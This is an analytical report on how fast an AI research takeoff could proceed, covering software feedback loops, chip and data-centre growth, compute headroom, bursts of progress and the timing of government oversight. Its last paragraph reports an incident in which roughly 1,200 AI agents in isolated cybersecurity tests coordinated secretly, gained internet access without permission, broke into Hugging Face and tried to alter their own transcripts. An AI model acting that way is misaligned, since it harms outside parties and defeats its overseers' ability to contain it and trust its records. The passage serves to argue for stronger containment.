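A software loop can double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. The 1/(1 − x) formula for linked loops also applies here, with x as the software loop's gain and the returns to research at 1. If x is 0.5, software progress settles at twice the rate that growth in staff and experimental computing power would produce alone. The gain of 0.56 from the 9% estimate gives 2.3 times that rate. Growth in training compute would raise the figure, because it also makes the AIs doing the research more capable. So a loop a little over half as strong as a self-sustaining one could produce roughly METR's doubling, although METR measured overall capability, not algorithmic efficiency.

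An observer could easily mistake one loop for the other while the outside inputs are growing, but the difference would appear if they stopped. Suppose, again for illustration, that efficiency has been improving ninefold a year, twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale, that β is 1, and that staff and chips are then frozen. With a loop gain of 0.56, progress falls back to its old pace after about a year, but with a gain of 1.2, it is almost 80% faster after a year than at the freeze and still accelerating.

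Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in the first case above, the acceleration doesn't compound, and we can't tell from a doubling alone which case applies.

### Measurements that would tell the difference

The most useful measure would be how much more research each new model makes possible than the one before it. Staff surveys usually compare the newest model with having no AI, which measures the total help so far. The loop depends on the latest addition to that help, which may be much larger or smaller than the average addition.

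Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of this. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same staff and computing power. If the models were five points apart, the teams with the newest model would be about 1.5 times as productive as the others with a gain of 9% per point, and 2.2 times as productive with a gain at the threshold. A trial of reasonable size could detect that difference if the company had a good measure of research output. Some teams would also have to accept the older model, which may be difficult because METR has encountered developers who didn't want to work without AI.

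Companies could publish other figures without running a trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With the first two, outsiders could calculate the returns to research for the period when AI was already helping and check whether the threshold is 15%. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such indicators in a standard form.

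Measuring the models is becoming harder. METR found that Mythos Preview was near the upper limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this problem is growing as the abilities relevant to AI research improve. The 15% threshold refers to points on an index built from benchmarks, so as models outgrow the benchmarks, it becomes harder to say how much each point adds to research.

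## How fast chips, power and factories can grow

If the software loop cannot sustain itself, software progress eventually depends on how fast the supply of computing power grows. AI hardware is growing extremely fast for a physical industry, partly because it is taking an increasing share of the world's memory chips and investment. That share cannot exceed 100%, so eventually either hardware growth must slow or the industries that supply it must grow faster.

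### Current growth rates

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a leading model (since 2020) | 4.8-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre (since 2024) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the total stock of AI chips (since 2022) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips (since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
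| Electrical power of the largest AI data centre (since 2024) | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Computing power per dollar (over six decades) | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year is probably the best guide to the next few years. Epoch AI's 3.3-fold figure for the total stock includes the rush after ChatGPT, when sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow to the same rate. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

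Training compute has outpaced the chip supply partly because companies have made their training runs longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to this and says runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Without this lengthening, training compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year.

Most hardware growth comes from buying more chips rather than better ones. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment about 2.5-fold. By these estimates, spending accounts for roughly 70% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

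However, raw computing power can understate what new hardware adds. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Ordering more and inventing something better

How quickly a company can add computing power depends on how much it wants. Epoch AI estimated the following lead times in 2025.

| What a company needs | Usual lead time | Example |
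|---|---|---|
| A few thousand rented chips | Almost none | Google Cloud takes reservations a few days ahead |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About 6 months | Meta needed 6 months to add 10,000 |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years | xAI built Colossus in 122 days |
| A data centre of more than a gigawatt | 1–3 years | Meta's Hyperion will take 4–5 |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years | Large American plants have taken 2–6 |
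| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years | Lithography machines take 12–18 months to arrive |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | TSMC's Arizona factory needs about 3 for construction alone |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay the next round of spending. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by about 2030. Allowing for lead times moved that date to about 2035, though Epoch AI thought the effect might be only half as strong.

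So far, investors have not waited. Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's computing stock at 2.2-fold a year in 2025, but its later figures show OpenAI's spending on computing growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The Next Web (2026) reports that forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

These lead times apply to making more of an existing product. Inventing a better one takes extra time, and the same factories then have to produce it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give a wartime example of each case. During the Second World War, the United States converted car factories to military production, and its tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year. The country started with almost no synthetic rubber industry, and building one took four years even with enormous government funding.

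AI would probably shorten the time it takes to design better chips much more than the time it takes to manufacture them. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to start with designs that existing factories can make. They think chips could become about 100 times better within the current technology, which would take 11 years at the historical rate. If AI did that research ten times as fast, the designs might be ready in little more than a year, but factories would still need months to mass-produce each generation.

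### Growing by taking a larger share

The clearest shortage now is in memory. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take up about half of the world's memory chip capacity (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). Phone makers are losing out, and IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It doesn't expect the shortage to ease until late 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

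The AI industry already takes half of the memory, so outbidding other buyers can at most double its supply. As a rough illustration, if AI's need for memory grew 2.5-fold a year, as computing power does, it would use up the other half in about nine months. After that, the industry could grow only as fast as manufacturers added capacity or engineers found ways to use less memory.

AI companies have more room to take chips from other users. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, theirs could grow fourfold a year for about three years before they were using all of it. A company could therefore expand quickly for a while even if the industry slowed. Speeding up the whole industry would be much harder, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks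 a faster buildout would require "dramatic economic changes".

Earlier steps in chip production also limit growth. According to figures that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki argues that ASML's output of lithography machines ultimately determines how many advanced chips the world can make.

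Finished chips also need data centres, and sites with a large power connection, permits and equipment are scarce, which is why Anthropic is using several developers at once. Local opposition could make these sites scarcer. The chip-industry newsletter *Weekly* describes protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and environmental damage. Data centres also became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

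### Whether spending can keep outgrowing the economy

American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The five companies in the table above can no longer easily pay for this growth from their own earnings. Their capital spending has been rising by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that, on those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. FactSet (2026) reports that the companies are turning to debt, new shares and leasing.

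Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Suppliers made much of this borrowing possible by promising to cover part of the losses if a customer stopped paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. Investors without that promise, who would also be among the last repaid, asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the other debt.

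Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing costs of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a total approaching $7 trillion by 2030. Both could be right at different times. The Anthropic case shows that a fast-growing company with strong backers can raise tens of billions, but raising trillions would require many more lenders to accept the same risk.

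Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits AI investment. For example, if AI investment kept growing 70% a year while the American economy grew 5%, its share of the economy would rise from 1.4% to 20% in about five and a half years. That is roughly the share that all American investment makes up now, going by the figures in Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

Analysts expect spending to level off well before then. Their consensus forecast, compiled in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays near that level until 2030. Their recent forecasts have been much too low, so this is weak evidence. But if they are right this time, growth in computing power would eventually slow to the 1.5-fold a year that comes from better chips.

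### What slower hardware growth would cost

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how such a slowdown would affect AI's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's computing power for research and training.

They assume that computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, so in their model, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If human researchers also contribute, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Without their contribution, if computing power grew 1.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 20 months instead of every seven.

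They partly tested the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ mainly in how much computing power went into training. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line that levelled off somewhat at the top.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

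Progress since then does not fit well with strict proportionality. The time horizon has recently been doubling every four months, which would have required computing power to grow about 1.75 times as fast as before, but chip sales show no such jump. Something else, perhaps AI's own research work, has been adding to progress, so a chip slowdown might slow progress less than these forecasts imply.

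### Faster construction and robot labour

Some of the lags could shrink. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while Denain and Rivière say equivalent projects outside China typically take two years or more. Much of the delay therefore comes from how people organise and approve construction. American environmental reviews alone took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. AI could prepare the paperwork faster, but it couldn't speed up decisions by officials or courts.

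An emergency effort might also add less than expected, because AI hardware is already growing at roughly a wartime pace. American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and Soviet tank production grew 1.9-fold. Computing power from new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, although some of that growth comes from better chips rather than more of them.

Robots could eventually do the building, but they have to be manufactured first. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, could support only about 500,000 robots a year. If robots able to do most manual work created enormous demand at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year looks clearly achievable,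 and 5 to 10 million looks plausible.

That estimate is far below the 100 million to a billion a year that 80,000 Hours suggests converted car factories could make. The lower estimate is more useful for the first few years because it accounts for parts and construction. But it assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build more robots, so it may be too low for later years.

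### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, asks how fast production could grow once robots can do all physical work. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each uses. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could expand if it put its output into more machines, including robot workers. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, physical output could double about every year. Doubling now takes decades, largely because extra factories need extra people to work in them.

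A much simpler calculation, which is not Binder's, shows what the result depends on. If machines produce 69% of their own value in new machines each year, and the new ones start work immediately, their number doubles in a year. If each new machine takes a year to build and install, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = 0.69 × e^(−g)

which gives g = 0.44 and a doubling time of about 19 months. A delay as long as the original doubling time therefore slows growth by only about a third. Binder's own estimate with construction lags is also well under two years.

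Getting started would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulations, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Others expect different speeds. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI model in which robots costing less than $10,000 lead to economic growth of 30% a year, doubling the economy about every 2.6 years. It also reports Forethought's argument that energy would limit the number of robots before raw materials did, and that 5% of solar energy could run 100 trillion of them. The eventual speed depends on how quickly a complete set of solar panels, chip factories and robots could copy itself. Fruit flies reproduce in about a week, so physical self-copying can be quick, but this is weak evidence about how quickly chip factories could be copied.

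If the number of chips made doubled every year and each year's chips were 1.5 times as good as the last, chip supply would triple annually, which is not much faster than today's 2.5-fold growth. AI hardware can already grow this fast because it is a small part of the economy and can draw resources from the rest. On Binder's assumptions, an industrial explosion would mainly let that growth continue after AI could no longer take a larger share of the economy. New production methods could make growth faster.

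Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than one that did not. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The argument from competition is also weaker for chips than for most goods, since only a few countries can make the most advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

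Binder calls a delay of a few years in building factories "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is reasonable for predicting whether an industrial explosion will happen. But a software takeoff might last only a year or two, in which case the delay would determine whether the factories played any part in it.

### How far apart the two timescales are

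Any argument that treats software as fast and hardware as slow depends on a large gap between their rates of progress. The table below gives an illustrative estimate of that gap. It combines Genewein and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress, three- to sixfold a year, with Davidson and Houlden's central guess that automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast.

| Situation | Software doubles in | Computing power doubles in | Ratio |
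|---|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 5–8 months | 9 months | 1.2–2 |
| Software progress eight times as fast | 2.5–4 weeks | 9 months | 10–16 |
| The same, with flat spending on chips | 2.5–4 weeks | 21 months | 22–35 |
| The same, with physical output doubling yearly | 2.5–4 weeks | 8 months | 8–13 |

At today's relative rates of software and hardware progress, neither can be treated as constant. If software progress sped up eightfold, treating hardware as constant would be a good approximation for a few months, because in three months software would improve between ninefold and 36-fold, while computing power would grow by about a quarter.

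Slower hardware growth makes the ratio in the table larger, but if r is below 1, it also lengthens the period before software follows hardware. With λ at 0.5, software's return to its resting growth rate has a half-life of 18 months when chips grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with 14 months at the older 3.3-fold rate.

Lead times also delay hardware growth. If AI made software research eight times as fast tomorrow, the chip supply would still depend on existing orders for roughly six months. New data centres would take another year or so to add computing capacity, and entirely new chip factories would not contribute until the early 2030s.

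## One surge, a steady climb or repeated bursts

Suppose AI takes over AI research and software improves quickly until it reaches the limit of what existing chips can support. Progress might then settle at the pace of hardware growth, which would make the takeoff a single surge. Or further bursts might follow, as new methods exploit the chips added since the previous burst. If those bursts were small and frequent, they would look like a steady climb.

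Compute headroom, the unused potential of existing chips, can build up and run down many times, which would make AI capability rise in steps. This pattern probably wouldn't be a relaxation oscillation, the cycle of repeated jumps studied in the mathematics of fast-slow systems, because nothing brings capability back down after a jump.

### How slow drift causes a sudden jump

The Dutch engineer Balthasar van der Pol found the classic example in vacuum-tube circuits in the 1920s. Katayama and Susuki (2024), in *Koopman Analysis of the Singularly-Perturbed van der Pol Oscillator*, write his equation in fast-slow form:

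ε dx/dt = x − x³/3 + y

dy/dt = −x

Here x is fast and y is slow. Holding y fixed and setting the first line to zero gives the curve y = x³/3 − x. Its outer branches, where x is above 1 or below −1, are stable, and the middle branch is unstable. The branches meet at the curve's two bends, which are called folds.

The system starts on the right-hand branch at x = 2, y = 2/3. Because x is positive, y falls slowly, and x moves from 2 towards 1. At x = 1, y = −2/3, the stable branch ends at a fold. The only stable resting value left is x = −2, so x jumps there. Because x is now negative, y rises, and x moves slowly from −2 to −1. There it reaches the other fold and jumps back to 2, and the cycle repeats.

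The slow drift takes nearly all the time. Along the curve, a small change in y equals (x² − 1) times the change in x, so the time spent on one branch is the integral of x − 1/x from 1 to 2, or 1.5 − ln 2 = 0.81. The whole cycle takes twice that, about 1.61, if the jumps are instantaneous. With ε at 0.01, Katayama and Susuki calculate a period of 1.91, and with ε at 0.1 it is 2.87, almost 80% longer than with instantaneous jumps. A tenfold gap between the timescales is therefore too small to produce sharp jumps. If automation made software progress eight times as fast, software would double roughly 10 to 16 times as fast as computing power, so any such jumps in AI probably wouldn't be sharp either.

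A fold alone does not produce a cycle. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, gives a simpler system:

ε dx/dt = −y − x²

dy/dt = 1

As y rises towards zero, x follows a stable branch. When y reaches zero, the branch ends and x falls without limit. x jumps only once, because y keeps rising and x has no other branch to land on. In van der Pol's equation, each jump reverses the direction of y, which brings the system back to the other fold. *Singularly perturbed phase response curves* (2015) describes a general version of this result, in which an S-shaped curve of resting values produces exactly one repeating cycle under some technical conditions.

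### Why capability would rise in steps

The growth models of AI contain no obvious fold. In the research equation with r below 1, software has one resting growth rate for each rate of chip growth, and it is always stable. If r is above 1, there is no resting rate, so none can disappear. Dolgonosov's model of knowledge production does have a fold, but the jump there is an irreversible collapse to zero.

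Something like a fold might appear when companies change methods. Suppose a new method becomes more efficient than the old one once training runs pass a certain size. Companies that switch at that size get faster progress afterwards but no jump. If they keep the old method for longer, efficiency jumps when they switch. If the new method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, roughly as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, waiting until training runs are 100 times that size would produce a fourfold jump. At the recent growth rate of training compute, the wait would take about three years, and the jump would be equal to about 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

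Capability is harder to reset. Researchers do not forget useful algorithms they have published or deployed, and companies keep their chips for years. The feedback loops do not reverse these gains, though a war or a ban could set AI back.

However, headroom can build up again. The following example is an interpretation of the models that none of them derives, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that current methods have stopped benefiting from extra chips while computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. After three years, the headroom is about 16-fold. If a new method then uses it up within six months, capability rises in that half year by as much as three years of chip growth can support, then levels off at the higher level until the next method arrives.

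Over several bursts, the average pace equals the pace of hardware growth, because each burst can use only the chips accumulated by then. A ten-year forecast could therefore rely on counting chips, but a one-year forecast would depend on whether a new method was about to appear. If new methods arrived every three months, each would add only about 26%, and the bursts would be hard to distinguish from a steady climb.

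The bursts would also come less regularly than the jumps in van der Pol's equation, which happen when the slow drift reaches the fold. A new training method could arrive whether the headroom was small or large.

### Spurts that need no new chips

Software can also advance in bursts on fixed hardware, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI can improve only part of model training. If training needs two processes whose computing costs add up, overall efficiency A is given by

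1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. For example, suppose process 2 accounts for 90% of the cost at the start, and AI doubles its efficiency every month but cannot improve process 1.

| Month | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Overall efficiency A | Growth during that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 82% |
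| 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 6.4 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 12% |

The AI works as well in month 6 as in month 1, but overall efficiency, A, can never pass 10. A 1% improvement in process 2 raises A by 0.9% at the start, but by only 0.12% after six months.

Suppose that AI then learns to improve process 1 at the same rate but stops improving process 2. Overall efficiency rises by 78% in the next month and approaches a new limit of about 71. This second spurt needs no reset, because the bottleneck has moved to process 2. An AI that could improve both processes from the start would have doubled efficiency every month, without spurts.

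Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. They cite an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same task suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. A spurt would look like this on a small scale, although the agents' results come from a single run on one task.

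### When a new paradigm moves the limit

In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that raises the limit of current methods can restart self-amplification after it has died out. Burtsev therefore expects several episodes if breakthroughs come one at a time, or one longer episode if the limit keeps rising quickly.

The size of the breakthrough matters, as an illustrative calculation from his equations shows. In his main scenarios, the reproduction number is

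R = (strength of feedback) × (X − x)/2

Here x is capability and X is the limit of current methods. In his "transient takeoff" case, the strength of feedback is close to 6 once capability is high. If X is 1 and x has reached 0.8, R is 0.6 and improvements fade from one cycle to the next. Suppose a breakthrough raises X to 1.5. R jumps to 2.1, and research immediately becomes more than five times as productive because easy improvements are available again. Improvements then grow from one cycle to the next until x reaches about 1.17, when R drops below 1 again.

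A smaller breakthrough that raised X to 1.1 would nearly double the pace of research, but R would only reach 0.9. Benchmarks might show a burst in both cases, though only the larger breakthrough would restart self-amplification. The model does not cover when breakthroughs arrive. If AI researchers could find them quickly, one episode might begin before the last had ended.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, suggests a rough way to judge how large future breakthroughs might be, based on how many are still needed. It counts three major paradigms so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many medium-sized breakthroughs, such as the Transformer. If advanced AI needs another 30 medium-sized ones, each will probably add a modest amount, but if it needs only one or two, each could be a large step.

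A large step could also come from what the project calls "missing gears", components without which the rest of a system barely works. For example, an emulation of a human brain that was 99% finished would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. Such a step does not require AI to improve itself, and either the step or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other.

One objection is that somebody would already have found a much more powerful paradigm if one existed. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) accepts that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he finds a few exceptions, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. The objection is also weaker for methods that work only in very large training runs, since nobody could have tested them until the chips existed.

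### The older argument about hardware overhang

Earlier writers discussed a similar possibility as "hardware overhang". AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, defines this in *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. The first such system could then quickly become thousands. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes a situation closer to compute headroom, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before.

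*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the common argument that cheap computing power on the scale of the human brain would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about that work, Sandberg says that an early takeoff would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If only the software is missing, hardware keeps accumulating until somebody develops it. At today's growth in chip sales, a five-year wait would give the first system about 100 times as much computing power.

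The argument needs some changes today because AI companies already buy chips as fast as they can, leaving less idle hardware to divert. Some people have argued for developing AI quickly so that the most advanced systems always need most of the available hardware. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* replies that this would not prevent an overhang. Chips freed at the end of a training run could run many copies of the new model. A model that initially needs a large part of the world's hardware might also discover much more efficient algorithms. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. This suggests a lot of room for improvement, but doesn't show how quickly AI could make those improvements.

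The amount of spare computing power available when human-level AI arrives can decide whether hardware interrupts a surge. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. Without hardware limits, software would take almost 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the hardware available at the start can support eight times what human-level AI needs, it never holds software back. If it can support only twice as much, his numbers imply a delay of nearly four years. The supply of chips is now growing much faster than in this example, but a faster software takeoff could still outpace it.

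### Pauses and jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for cases in which outside events stopped a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving. It found no good example of progress then catching up with the old trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of World War II, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It then stopped rising again, without quite returning to its old trend. Little money went into this contest, so engineers might have adopted jet engines sooner in a more important technology.

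AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that AI would catch up after a pause. Governments seldom lift bans completely, and investors and researchers may move elsewhere in the meantime. AI companies buy many of the world's most advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow chip development too. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts expects something between full catch-up and a return to the old rate of progress.

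The evidence is better for staircases caused by the technology itself. Optical cables improved in generations, each of which advanced quickly and then levelled off. The move from the third generation to the fourth needed three technical changes at once, so it came later than expected from the trend and brought faster growth. Progress in particle accelerators followed three such curves between about 1930 and 2010, slowing as old designs reached their limits and speeding up when new ones arrived. Neither technology had to lose its earlier gains before advancing again.

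### What the record of AI shows

AI's overall record looks smoother. Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as steady. They also report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. One reason for this smoothness may be that inventions such as the Transformer take years to have their full effect, because their advantage grows with the size of training runs.

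Reasoning models are a more recent test. By one estimate, they were worth a tenfold increase in basic training compute, or about 15 index points, which is slightly more than a year of progress at the recent pace. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out, and the average pace stayed high for the next two years. This looks more like a steeper climb than a burst followed by a plateau. The whole gain would have shown up as an obvious step if it had arrived at once, but companies may have improved the new training method gradually over many releases.

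An index built from many benchmarks can hide jumps in particular abilities, so this evidence is mainly about overall progress. It is also a weak test of what would happen after automation, because people did most of the research during this period and companies kept adding both chips and staff. Useful methods may also have arrived too often for much headroom to build up.

### Telling the patterns apart

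The three patterns would leave different traces in data on capability and computing power.

| Pattern | Overall progress | Effect of new methods |
|---|---|---|
| One surge | Speeds up after automation, then slows until it follows hardware growth | Too small to start another surge |
| Steady climb | Stays close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale | Small, frequent gains |
| Repeated bursts | Alternates between slow and very fast periods | Large gains on chips that already exist |

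If accumulated chips cause the bursts, a longer wait should usually lead to a larger burst. If the bursts come only from lucky discoveries, their size should be mostly unrelated to the wait. If a moving bottleneck causes them, the part of training that had limited the last burst would suddenly start to improve.

Collecting this evidence could take years, because the first of many bursts looks exactly like a single surge until the second begins. In the example with a new method every three years, observers would have to wait through at least one long plateau, during which they might wrongly conclude that software had permanently slowed to hardware's pace.

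Some systems give a warning before they jump. Kuehn explains that they often fluctuate more widely near a fold, as well as recovering more slowly from disturbances. A burst caused by a new method might give no such warning, because the old method doesn't have to start failing first. Measuring compute headroom could show how large the next burst might be, but not when it would come.

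## When oversight can still change the outcome

Governments could slow AI development by restricting sales of new chips, pausing work in data centres, or making companies pass a safety review before they train a stronger model. Each measure acts on a different loop, so the loop that sets the speed of takeoff determines which measures can still help and how early they have to start.

### Chip limits and compute headroom

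If hardware sets the pace, limiting the chip supply slows AI. If existing chips still have a lot of unused potential, the limit has little effect until software has used it up. The capped model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, gives an idea of the delay. Suppose AI takes over the research when the level of the algorithms (A) is 1 and training compute (T) is 100, and a government freezes T the same day. A doubles every month, so it reaches 100 after

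log₂ 100 = 6.6 months

By then capability has risen from 100 to 10,000 with no new chips. The table compares this with a case where T keeps doubling every seven months. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Months after automation | Rise in capability with T frozen | Rise with T growing | How much the freeze lowers capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 11-fold | 1.3 times |
| 6.6 | 100-fold | 193-fold | 1.9 times |
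| 12 | 100-fold | 1,080-fold | 11 times |
| 24 | 100-fold | 11,600-fold | 116 times |

A government that judged the freeze after six months would probably think it had failed, but by the second year the freeze makes an enormous difference.

Capability stops at T², so an earlier freeze stops it at a lower level. A freeze seven months before automation, when T was still 50, would hold capability to 2,500 instead of 10,000, and a freeze seven months before that would hold it to 625. This is a good argument for limiting chips before AI can do the research, but how much a limit would achieve depends on the real headroom, which nobody has measured.

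Restricting the use of existing chips works faster than restricting the supply of new ones. In the research equation with λ at 0.5, taking nine-tenths of AI researchers' chips away immediately cuts the speed of software progress by about two-thirds. In the same equation, a slowdown in chip supply takes years to have most of its effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads, which would require distinguishing those workloads from ordinary customer use.

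A hardware limit could also let software improvements build up unused. In Burtsev's model, a shortage restricts which AI systems companies can deploy but doesn't slow research. If the available hardware can support only three-quarters of what human-level AI needs, both human-level AI and superintelligence arrive late, but the software keeps improving in the meantime. Lifting the limit would then bring those improvements into use quickly. Burtsev accepts that computing power can also speed up research, in which case a shortage would slow software progress too.

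### If software runs away on existing chips

When r is above 1, freezing the chip supply does not stop the acceleration, and waiting for clear evidence uses up much of the time available. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that fully automated research would become ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and their central values for λ and β make each doubling take about 76% as long as the one before. The estimate also assumes that r stays the same and that no shortage of computing power or data slows progress.

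The paper's equation also implies that the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the equation reaches infinity, though the paper does not derive this. About 19 months are left at the start. When progress is twice as fast as at the start, about nine and a half months are left, and when it is ten times as fast, less than two.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's assessment took about 12 weeks from the start of its work at Anthropic to publication. If an equally long assessment began when the pace doubled, progress would be almost three times the original pace by publication, and fewer than seven months would remain before the equation reached infinity. The equation would surely fail before then, but a government would still have much less time to act than a doubling suggests.

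Many safeguards take longer than that to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical protections can take years, so they want governments to prepare measures and activate them as evidence comes in. For example, a legislature could decide now who may order a pause and what evidence would justify one, instead of starting that debate during a takeoff.

Some containment also has to be in place before an experiment begins. The paper describes a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter their own transcripts. The paper suggests requiring companies to run certain evaluations on networks with no outside connection.

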